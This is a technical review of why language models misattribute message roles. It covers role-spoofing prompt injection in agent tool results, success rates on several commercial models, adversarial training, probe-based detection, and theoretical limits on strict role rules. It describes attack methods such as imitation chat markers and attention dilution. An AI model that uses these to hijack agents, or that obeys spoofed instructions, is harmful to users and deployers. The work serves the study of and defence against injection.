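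Examples with random sentences before the instruction reduced this problem too. But the researchers expected such repairs to go on endlessly, so they tried leaving a gap in the position numbers between the roles instead. They suggest that pretrained models are very good at marking the start of a text, while role markers are rare in pretraining data and give only a weak signal. However, making the markers more distinctive by also training their embedding vectors didn't help much. Resistance to the two Tensor Trust attacks went from 33% each to 35% and 32%.

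### Impersonating the user on larger models

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,300 examples might use shortcuts that a large commercial model does not. Edelman and colleagues tested large commercial models with what they call role spoofing, in which a tool result imitates the structure and content of a user message.

They wanted to know whether models treat the imitation as a real user. A raw attack success rate doesn't show this, because a model may refuse a suspicious request no matter who makes it. So they used AgentDojo's workspace tasks and gave each model the attacker's task in two ways. In the control, the real user asked for it after the original task was done. In the attack, the tool result contained an imitation of the model's reply, followed by an imitation user message with the request. They ran more than 100 random pairs of tasks per model. The table shows how often each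 model carried out the attacker's task, in percent.

| Model | Request from the tool result | Request from the user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63.1 |

The attack's fairly low success rate against Claude Opus 5, 29.7%, reflects the model's caution about the tasks rather than recognition of their source, because it carried out the same tasks only 28.6% of the time when the user asked. The ratio of the first rate to the second is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model prefers injections to users.

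Edelman and colleagues used a permissive threat model in which the attacker could put any text into the tool result, without the changes to quotation marks and line breaks that many tools make. The tokenizer still split imitation markers into ordinary tokens, so the attacker could not forge a reserved one. With AgentDojo's default format, which does make such changes, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack didn't work on Claude Opus 5. When the results were formatted as JSON, with the attack's quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratios for the two models were 82.6% and 83.6%. An agent's exposure therefore depends partly on how its tools format their results, which is irrelevant to the correct rule.

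In a second set of tests, the researchers drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of 24, which covered bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating. The model therefore had little reason to find the attacker's request stranger than the user's. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and at least 98.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the injection 72.5% of the time, but its ratio of 96.3% on AgentDojo suggests that this resistance doesn't carry over to other settings.

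### Who said what

These attacks combine false structure with false content, so they can't show which cue a model relies on. Edelman and colleagues separated the two cues with a test without agent tasks. They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred only once in it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. Then they compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

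Researchers tested misleading content by putting several consecutive real messages inside a single message, without imitation markers, and asking about one that came from a different role than the enclosing message. To test misleading structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the sender, and surrounded some of it with imitation markers. They tried several imitation styles on each model and kept the most effective.

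Every model tested made both kinds of mistake, in different proportions. Imitation structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content almost never did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to content than to structure. The exact proportions are uncertain because the results depended on how the question was worded, and a model may use different cues when it acts than when it is asked about a message. Still, a model that followed the correct rule would have passed both versions of the test.

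### How training can move a model from one wrong rule to another

The differences between models may come from their training. Edelman and colleagues examined this with two-layer toy networks trained from scratch. The toy conversations consist of random tokens, but user and tool messages have different token distributions, so a message's content indicates its role. The distribution of the model's replies also depends on whether the previous message came from a user or a tool, so the network has to identify that message's role to predict the reply.

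Training had three stages, modelled on those of a real chat model:

- In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers, and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
- In instruction tuning, all conversations had genuine reserved markers, and content always matched the role.
- In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained messages with the other role's content, while the replies still followed the true role.

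The researchers then tested each network on clean conversations and on three kinds of injection.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | correct | correct |
| Misleading content | fooled | correct |
| Imitation markers | correct | fooled |
| Both | fooled | fooled |

Over 64 training runs, the network usually attended almost entirely to nearby content after instruction tuning. After adversarial training, in which content could be misleading, it relied instead on the latest role word that seemed to open a message, without distinguishing genuine start tokens from imitations. The two-layer circuit predicts that this can happen, because the adversarial examples contained no imitation markers and so provided no training signal to change η.

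The set-up makes this outcome more likely because the imitation markers correctly labelled the speakers in a tenth of the pretraining conversations, which gave them a real meaning. This is a reasonable model of real pretraining, since the web contains dialogues and chat transcripts with typed labels, but a network that had never seen typed markers might react to them less.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, gave a similar result. The researchers trained one copy to attribute messages correctly despite misleading content, and another to do so despite imitation markers. They tested both on injections not in the training data. The table shows percent accuracy on the attribution test.

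| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Other imitation markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each copy learned to fully resist the kind of injection it had trained on, including new examples, but stayed almost as vulnerable as before to the other kind. A copy that had learned the correct rule would have scored 100% in every row.

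The perfect scores are also some evidence that developers can train this weakness away. Edelman and colleagues accept that adding such examples to the training data may entirely solve the attacks they studied in future models, but they consider this solution brittle because it doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right mechanism. Their experiment doesn't settle the question, since they trained no copy on both kinds of injection at once. They also chose the new imitation formats in advance, whereas Zhan and colleagues' search had found effective substitutes that don't look like markers.

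### Probes trained on random tokens

Even if training doesn't reliably produce the correct rule, software can check the model's role signal, because the software knows the true role of every message. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each part of a tool result. This caught every successful injection on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But when the injection also told the model to answer that everything came from a tool, the detection rate fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

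Linear probes worked better. The researchers generated conversations with genuine markers and filled the messages with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They then trained a probe to predict, from the hidden states at each token, whether that token belonged to a tool result. Because random tokens have no style or meaning, the probe had to learn the traces that markers and turn order leave in the hidden states. If the probe later classifies part of a real tool result as something else, the software flags an injection.

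On both models, the probes detected more than 99% of successful injections with no false alarms on the clean test conversations, even though their training data contained no injections or coherent sentences. They also detected the injections that had made the model's answers wrong. Probes trained on single messages, as Ye and colleagues did, performed worse, even after the researchers picked the best of more than 100 versions. Probes trained on examples of injections also performed worse.

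The test injections ranged from plain text without markers to complete imitations of the template. A probe trained only on genuine structure still recognised them, so user-like content and imitation markers must both shift the hidden states in much the same direction as a real user marker. The detector works because the errors in the model's role signal are consistent and the software can compare the signal with the true role.

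As a defence, the method can't detect an injection that persuades the model without impersonating anyone. The misleading instruction in the test was aimed at the model's answers, not at the probe, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would perform against an attacker who searches for text that fools both.

### Language tags in translation

Translation systems have had a similar problem since before chat models existed. A multilingual system often receives a tag, such as a token for German, that specifies the output language. The correct rule is even simpler than the one for roles, because the tag has a fixed place and no one is trying to forge it. Yet these systems sometimes write in another language, which researchers call off-target translation. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*,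 identified this as the main reason for poor translations for language pairs that a system had not trained on.

*Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to the training data. Most available translations have English on one side, so a system may learn to translate between English and French and between English and German, but never from French to German. In this data, a French sentence always comes with an English translation, so the rule "translate French into English" fits as well as "translate into the language the tag names". When someone later gives the system a French sentence and a German tag, the first rule produces English and the second produces German.

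Gu and colleagues measured the dependence with the mutual information *I*(*i*; *z*) between the source language *i* and the output language *z*. It is 0 if the source language gives no information about the output language, as should be the case when the tag alone determines it. During training, translation between untrained pairs got worse as *I*(*i*; *z*) rose. They then used machine translation to create examples for the missing pairs, so that every language was paired with every other. This broke the correlation between source and output languages and greatly improved the translations.

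*Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that a translation system's scores on the language pairs it was trained on reveal little about the rule it has learned. The paper compared four ways of placing tags for the source and target languages. On one dataset, all four scored between 32.3 and 32.6 on trained pairs, as measured by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. On untrained pairs, the systems translated into the wrong language between 9% and 94% of the time. The lowest rate came from using only the target tag, and the highest from putting both tags before the source sentence, the arrangement that scored best on trained pairs.

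When a translation comes out in the wrong language, it is usually the language that the correlation predicts. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained mainly to study this failure. Between language pairs it had not been trained on, 29% of its translations were off-target, and 77% of those were in English. For example, it translated a French sentence with a German tag into fluent English. When Chen and colleagues gave each language a separate vocabulary, the off-target rate rose to 84%. They think the system could then identify the source language so easily that it ignored the tag.

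The same explanation therefore applies to these systems, but it isn't the only one. Chen and colleagues also found more errors between languages with similar vocabularies, and separating the vocabularies only on the output side lowered the off-target rate from 29% to 5%. Faulty data also contributes. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) found that 5.8% of the training examples in one dataset had a "translation" in the wrong language. Removing them lowered one system's off-target rate on untrained pairs from 20.6% to 7.0%.

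Attention also plays a part. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) argues that output "cannot strictly depend on" the tag because the other source tokens dilute it. The researchers inserted a copy of the tag for each source token and blocked the output from attending directly to the source sentence, so all source information had to pass through the copies. In two systems of the same basic design, off-target rates fell from 22.2% to 4.7% and from 19.0% to 3.7%.

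Recent chat models rarely make this mistake. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on translation into languages such as Arabic and Thai. GPT-5-Chat inserted Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of its replies and Latin letters in 0.67%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rates were 0.00% and 0.35%. When Qwen3-8B switched languages by mistake, a token in the right language was nearly always among its top three candidates. The researchers attribute some of these errors to the output vectors, which tend to be longer for tokens of common languages and so raise those tokens' scores. A spurious link between source and output language does not explain such errors well.

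Ordinary fine-tuning may also do little to discourage wrong-language output. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), the models' loss on mixed-language outputs kept falling during fine-tuning, so these outputs became more probable. Adding an explicit penalty for unwanted languages largely stopped the mixing. Training on role markers could have the same problem, since examples of correct replies don't directly penalise the replies a model would give after mistaking a role.

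The translation problem was much easier to repair than role spoofing. *How Far can 100 Samples Go?* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) took a system trained on English-centred data and fine-tuned it on a single sentence and its translations, with one example for each pair of languages. The off-target rate fell from 51.8% to 1.9%. With 100 sentences, training on a random tenth of the language pairs worked about as well as training on all of them. The system evidently already had a usable representation of the tag, and it learned to rely on it from a few examples in which the source language no longer predicted the output. In Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, removing one misleading cue left another that an attacker could use just as well.

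## Do distributed representations rule out a strict rule?

The failures in translation and role spoofing came partly from gaps in the training data, which better data might fill. A more basic objection is that better data wouldn't be enough, because a neural network has no suitable place for a strict rule. A processor keeps a program's privilege level in a register that ordinary programs can't write to. In a transformer, the marker and all the other visible text contribute to the same hidden states, so it seems the marker can influence the result but never fully determine it.

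*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes neural networks as satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once. Such a network may look as if it follows hard rules, but Smolensky expected its behaviour to deviate from them because the network isn't interpreting any rules.

The objection to strict rules for role markers rests on three properties of standard transformers: their features share dimensions, attention gives some weight to every visible token, and the output changes continuously with the hidden states. These properties limit exact rules less than one might expect.

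### Features that share dimensions

A representation is local if every item has its own unit, and distributed if every item is a pattern across many units. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) illustrates both with NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk's input was local, with a separate unit for each letter at each of seven positions. Its output was distributed because each sound was a pattern of features, such as "nasal" or "front", and many sounds shared each feature.

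Role is probably a distributed feature too. In a simplified picture, a hidden state is

*h* = *r* *u* + Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

where *u* is the direction for role, and *r* is +1 for user text and −1 for tool text. The *f*ᵢ are the directions for other features, such as topic and tone, and *x*ᵢ is the strength of each. If all the directions have length 1, reading the role along *u* gives

*u* · *h* = *r* + Σᵢ *x*ᵢ cos θᵢ

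where θᵢ is the angle between *f*ᵢ and *u*. Every feature that isn't perpendicular to *u* therefore interferes with the role. Smolensky calculated how much interference to expect between random directions. In *N* dimensions, the average size of the cosine is √(2 / (π(*N* − 1))), or about 0.012 for *N* = 4,096.

Suppose 80 other features are active on the library's opening-hours page, each with strength 1. On an ordinary page, some push towards "user" and some towards "tool", so they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.14, far too little to hide a role signal of −1. But if an attacker finds text whose 80 features all push towards "user", the total is about 1, which cancels the tool signal. Tests on ordinary pages would almost never reveal this failure. Real overlaps may also be much larger than random ones, since a user-like tone and a user marker usually occur together.

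Such overlaps let a network store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, found this in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct many features, when most features were inactive most of the time. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used a similar network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and found that superposition and robustness each affected the other. The evidence from deep networks is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a recent study by Stevinson and colleagues measured only correlations there.

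Superposition doesn't stop a network from storing one feature exactly, however. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible when the features' directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. In 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can be independent, so the network can't recover all 100 features this way. But a designer could reserve one of a hidden state's 4,096 numbers for the role and store everything else in the other 4,095. Every cos θᵢ would then be 0, and the reading would be exactly *r*. The models that Ye and colleagues probed evidently don't reserve the measured role direction in this way, though they may reserve another.

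### One marker among 100,000 tokens

Even a reserved number has to get its value from the marker, and standard transformers move information between tokens through attention. Suppose a head gives the tool marker a score 10 points higher than each of the other *n* − 1 tokens it can see. The marker's weight is then

1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)e⁻¹⁰).

The marker's weight is about 0.96 with 1,000 tokens but only 0.18 with 100,000, although the marker still has by far the highest score. The table shows the weight for three different leads.

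| Visible tokens | Lead of 6 | Lead of 10 | Lead of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.9997 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dilution is unavoidable in a standard transformer if the text is long enough. The input vectors come from a finite set and the layers are continuous, so a head's scores stay within a range of fixed width δ, whatever the text's length. In a text of *n* tokens, each token's weight is therefore at most e^δ / *n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

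They measured δ in two of Google's small open models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, δ averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.7. A lead of 10 is therefore realistic for a sharp head but well above average. They also trained a small network with one attention head to pick out the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

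A low weight doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. The first symbol's weight follows the formula above. Every other symbol contributes exactly zero to the head's output, so the output has the correct sign at any length, though it shrinks as the string gets longer. In a second version, the other symbols do contribute, and the answer is reliable only if the lead is greater than log(*n* − 1). A lead of 10 is enough for about 22,000 tokens.

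Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a more general bound. Changing one earlier token in a transformer's input changes the hidden state at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input length *n*. In a long enough prompt, replacing a single tool marker with a user marker would therefore have little effect. But the bound limits the model's confidence, not its accuracy, and Hahn noted that proving similar limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. The constant can also be very large. With a lead of 10, it is around e¹⁰, so the bound is of little use below about 22,000 tokens.

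An attacker doesn't need a long page to dilute the marker's weight. If 50 tokens on the page have scores only 3 points below the marker's, they reduce its weight to 0.29. An imitation marker may work this way if it gets a high score from a head that detects real ones. The forgeries on InjecAgent succeeded with a single poisoned tool result, so dilution by length is probably not the main cause of those failures.

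### Continuous responses

If someone moved the tool marker's vector gradually towards the user marker's, the probability that the library's model sends the email would also change gradually. There must therefore be a borderline region where the model is about as likely to send the email as not, and an attacker can look for text that falls in or beyond it. Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1 whose vectors already work as well as the marker's.

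A continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no maximum steepness if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large. For bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) found that the maximum grows with the number of tokens *n*, at worst in proportion to √*n* and on real data at least as fast as the fourth root of *n*.

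These results are consistent with Hahn's bound because they allow small changes to all tokens at once, whereas Hahn considered a change to one token. Together, they are unfavourable for role markers because, as a prompt gets longer, one marker may matter less while many small influences from the surrounding text can have a larger combined effect.

The objection leaves out the fact that prompts are discrete. The network only receives vectors from a table with a fixed number of rows, so a prompt can supply a vector halfway between two markers only if some token happens to have one. The network's steep boundary could therefore lie in a gap where no token has a vector.

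### Exact bits from continuous voltages

Digital circuits rely on such gaps. A chip represents exact bits with continuous, noisy voltages. Suppose each gate outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1, and the next gate reads anything below 0.8 volts as 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as 1. Noise smaller than 0.4 volts can't change the bit. The next gate also outputs a clean voltage, so small errors don't accumulate from gate to gate.

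A transformer can do the same. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, used an ordinary feedforward layer to compute

*f*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x* − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 3/4)

where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is continuous, but it is exactly 0 for every *x* up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for every *x* from 3/4 upwards. If an attention head should output 0 or 1 and its error is at most 1/4, the layer restores the exact bit.

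The comparison is limited because chip designers keep noise within the margin by controlling the wiring and the power supply, while the "noise" in a language model comes from the text, some of which an attacker may have written. To get a strict role signal, a designer would have to prove that the error stays below 1/4 for every possible page.

### Transformers built to follow a rule

Yang and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for a class of rules. One of the basic operations in these rules is "since", where "A since B" means that B was true at some point and A has been true from then on. The rule for tool text has this form, because text is tool output if no other role's marker has appeared since the last tool marker.

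Their construction finds the latest role marker with one attention head that has a slight bias toward later markers, much as the second layer of Edelman and colleagues' circuit does. The head's error is at most 4e⁻³, or about 0.20, so the feedforward layer can round the result to an exact bit. If only trusted software can place markers, no wording on a web page can change that bit. The construction works at any input length with the same parameters, whereas Edelman and colleagues' circuit has a maximum length.

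The drawback is the size of the scores. In the version that doesn't know the prompt's length in advance, the head's preference for later markers depends on 1/*j*, where *j* is the marker's position. These values differ by only about 1/*j*² for neighbouring positions, so the scores have to grow with the square of the position to separate them. At token 100,000 the scores reach about 30 billion, where 32-bit arithmetic rounds to multiples of 2,048. The scores of two neighbouring markers would differ by only about 3, so rounding would erase the difference.

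If the network has access to the input length, or uses its maximum context length instead, the scores grow only in proportion to *n* and stay below a million at 100,000 tokens. 32-bit arithmetic can handle scores of that size, but the 16-bit formats that models often use can't. Scores this large make attention exact in practice, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds a token's weight to zero if its score is more than about 104 points below the highest score.

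A simpler lookup needs a much smaller lead. If there is only one marker and all other tokens have equal attention scores, a marker score 12.6 higher than theirs gives the marker three quarters of the weight among 100,000 tokens. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*, so Chiang and Cholak proposed multiplying all attention scores by log *n*. In their task, a lead of 1 before multiplying then gives the first symbol at least half of the weight at any length.

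People can also write a rule as a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and compile it. Tracr, DeepMind's 2023 compiler, turns many RASP programs into transformer weights that handle inputs up to a length the programmer sets. But RASP's attention gives equal weight to a chosen set of tokens and none to the rest, which softmax cannot do exactly. Chiang and Cholak therefore caution that writing a rule in RASP doesn't prove that a standard transformer can follow it.

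| Construction | Length | Scores | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, fixed scores | any | constant lead | the output shrinks as 1/*n*, so precision must increase |
| Chiang and Cholak, scaled scores | any | lead grows as log *n* | the gap between answers stays wide enough |
| Yang and colleagues, known length | any | grow as *n* | must resolve differences of about 3 |
| Yang and colleagues, unknown length | any | grow as *n*² | must resolve differences of about 3 |
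| RASP | any | exact selection, no softmax | the language assumes exact operations |

Another option is hard attention, in which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight. This removes dilution, but Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers this way tends not to work well. Hard attention also doesn't stop other tokens from outscoring the role marker. Hahn proved that for any hard-attention transformer, fixing a small, suitably chosen share of the input can make the output independent of nearly all the rest. Hard attention therefore helps with roles only if the attacker's text can never outscore the genuine marker.

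### Different prompts give different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under their assumptions, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability 1. The opening-hours page therefore produces one state under a tool marker and another under a user marker, even if every other token is the same. This means the mixing in a transformer almost surely doesn't erase the role, which no later layer could recover once it was lost.

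To prove this, take two different prompts and let *D*(θ) be the squared distance between their last hidden states in a network with parameters θ. The network is composed of analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point, so *D* is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as *x*² − 3*x* + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2.

One choice of parameters that separates the prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass on that token's vector. If they first differ at an earlier position, an attention head can put almost all its weight on that position.

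Random initial parameters have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given maximum length, so the result holds for all of them at once. It also holds after training, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set with no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on several models and found no two with the same last hidden state. They also recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2's hidden states with no errors, though they used the states at every position, not just the last. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search method and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. Most of the errors involved common words such as articles and prepositions, whose embedding vectors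 have many close neighbours.

The theorem is a good answer to the claim that mixing destroys the marker, but it doesn't establish that the marker has a strict meaning. It assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A hidden state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at lengths above about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a last hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless found no such pairs when they rounded the models' weights to 4 or 8 bits.

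The theorem also gives no minimum distance between states. Two states could differ by too little to affect later layers or the final choice of token. Hahn's bound allows this, since the effect of one marker may shrink towards zero as the input gets longer, without ever reaching it. On GPT-2, the smallest distance between prompts levelled off as they got longer. But those prompts were unrelated texts that differed in many tokens, so the test doesn't show how far apart two prompts are when they differ only in a role marker.

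The theorem is also limited because it holds even for an untrained, randomly initialised network. Its hidden state differs for each role and each change of a comma, but the network has no rule for using these differences.

### Possible networks and trained networks

The constructions show that a transformer can have a faithful role representation even though its features share dimensions and its attention is soft. The distributed-representation argument therefore doesn't rule out a strict rule when the maximum length is fixed and precision is sufficient. The constructions don't show whether training would find such a rule.

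Chiang and Cholak found that a transformer can be capable of computing a rule but unable to learn it. They built one that decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but they could not train one to do this under any settings they tried. Transformers learned to check the first symbol much more easily, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. When the researchers multiplied the attention scores by log *n*, training produced perfect accuracy at every training length they tested. The role rule resembles the first-symbol task because its answer also depends on very few tokens, so there is some reason to think a suitable architecture could learn it. But they tested on random strings, not on text written by an attacker.

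Ordinary training also does little to produce wide margins. Veličković and colleagues proved that sharp attention requires large weights. They suggest that once a head is sharp enough for the training examples, the gradient that would widen its margin may vanish. Training would then stop with a margin wide enough for typical text, which fits the high success rates of attackers who search for unusual text.

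Even an exact role bit would only identify which words came from the library's visitor. The network would still have to infer from their meaning whether the visitor is asking for an email.

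## Has strict role meaning been proved impossible, or can it be guaranteed?

A hand-built transformer can follow a strict role rule, so no correct theorem can show that every transformer must break one. Several papers nevertheless offer proofs that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, or bad behaviour under hostile prompts in general. Each proof makes assumptions about the model or the defence, and its implications for role markers depend on whether those assumptions hold.

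### The inseparability theorem

The proof most relevant to role markers is in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026). The paper models a prompt as trusted text *s* followed by untrusted text *u*. Both texts use the same embedding table, and the network turns the whole sequence into probabilities for its possible actions. Some actions are control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to the model's memory.

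Pant and colleagues call their security property Semantic-Faithful Control. If *C*(*s*, *u*) stands for the probabilities of the control decisions, the property requires that

*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′) for every *s*, whenever *u* and *u*′ have the same meaning for the task.

A web page may therefore affect a tool call through its meaning but not through its encoding. Suppose one version of the library's page contains a planted request in plain English, and another contains the same request in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model would have to be equally likely to send the email in both cases.

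The proof has three parts, and the first is about telling trusted from untrusted text by looking at a hidden state. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = (1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same state. Suppose 10% of trusted states and 10% of untrusted states fall in a shared region where nothing distinguishes them, and all the others are distinct. TV is then 0.9. The best classifier gets the distinct states right and half of the shared ones wrong, so its error rate is 5%.

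The second part, control-path exposure, means that untrusted text enters the computation that produces the control decisions. At the position where the model chooses its next action, an attention head adds up weighted vectors from trusted and untrusted tokens. A useful model has to give the untrusted tokens some weight, because otherwise the library's model could not report the closing time.

The third part is a lemma about finite coverage. Training covers only finitely many of the endless ways to rephrase, translate or encode a request. Correct behaviour on those examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest unless something in the architecture forces it.

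Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared network can guarantee the property, and that such a network therefore cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection. They exempt architectures that use separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, block attention between them, or leave control decisions to outside software. They also exempt networks in which every token carries an unchangeable role tag, and count ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings, as an early example.

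### Shared words and separate hidden states

The error formula is correct, but it gives a positive error rate only if TV is below 1. TV is certain to be below 1 for embedding vectors, because "Saturday" selects the same row of the embedding table in every role. Pant and colleagues compared word frequencies in collections of system prompts and user messages, and found that the two distributions shared 52 to 55% of their probability, depending on the tokenizer. This shared probability equals 1 − TV, so someone who saw a single token without its context would guess its source wrongly at least 26 to 27% of the time.

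A network's hidden states depend on context as well as on the current token, and Pant and colleagues only assume that these states overlap for trusted and untrusted text. The two-layer circuit of Edelman and colleagues is a counterexample. Each word has the same embedding in a user message as in a tool result, but the circuit's final role signal is always positive after one and always negative after the other. The two sets of hidden states therefore never overlap, and the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is 1.

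Pant and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a model with completely separated states could not process user input in the same space as instructions. But a network can reserve one number in each hidden state for the role and use the remaining numbers to represent both kinds of text in the same way.

The assumption may even be false for ordinary models whose markers are unforgeable. In these models, trusted and untrusted words always end different token sequences, which almost surely give different hidden states under the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. The formula describes the best possible classifier, which could use any difference, however small, so its error rate would be 0 in exact arithmetic. Real networks confuse roles because their later layers respond only to much larger differences, and the formula doesn't measure that problem.

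If an attacker can produce genuine reserved tokens, some untrusted sequences are identical to trusted ones. Pant and colleagues treat all special tokens as if they can be forged this way. That is true in badly configured software, but not when the encoder keeps reserved tokens out of untrusted text.

Control-path exposure also does not prove that text can change a particular decision. Later layers may remove the text's effect after it enters a hidden state, as the rounding layer does in Yang and colleagues' construction.

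### From "not guaranteed" to "fails"

The most serious gap is in the last step of the proof. Pant and colleagues conclude that the required equality "fails" because training cannot guarantee the right behaviour on an encoding it did not cover. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply a failure. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums doesn't guarantee that its next answer will be right, but it gives no reason to think the answer will be wrong.

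A network that refuses every request is a simple counterexample. Its control decisions are the same for all inputs, so they are the same for any two inputs with the same meaning. One could object that the theorem doesn't apply to such a network, because untrusted text has no path to its control decisions.

A less trivial network avoids this objection. Suppose it describes web pages freely, but whether it calls the email tool depends only on one number in its hidden state, copied from the system text. The page's words enter the same hidden state, so the network meets the exposure condition. No encoding of the page can change the tool call, so the network also has the property.

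Pant and colleagues could reply that such weights amount to enforced separation and are therefore exempt from the theorem. But the exemption would then cover every network whose weights guarantee the property, which would reduce the theorem to the tautology that a network without a guarantee has no guarantee.

Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeys every command on every web page, in any encoding, has the property. Suppose another model never obeys a planted request to send an email, but openly refuses it 99% of the time in English and 98% of the time in base64, and otherwise ignores it. That model lacks the property because its rate of refusal depends on the encoding.

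### What the measurements support

To support the assumption about hidden states, Pant and colleagues ran 300 texts from their system-prompt collections and 300 user messages through Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the hidden states over each text and compared the two groups at five layers. The difference between the groups, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), was 0.61 at layer 0, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. They took this to mean that the groups never fully separate and grow more alike in the layers closest to the output.

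MMD can't establish overlap, because two groups can be completely distinct and still close together. Suppose every trusted state is at one point and every untrusted state is at another, a tenth of MMD's length scale away. Then TV is 1, but MMD is only about 0.1. The texts also differed in content, so the numbers may mostly reflect differences in writing between system prompts and chat messages.

A better test would put the same text under different markers and look at single tokens, as Ye and colleagues did when they trained their probes. They later found that the role scores followed style more than markers, which is stronger evidence of overlap, but only along the directions the probes measure.

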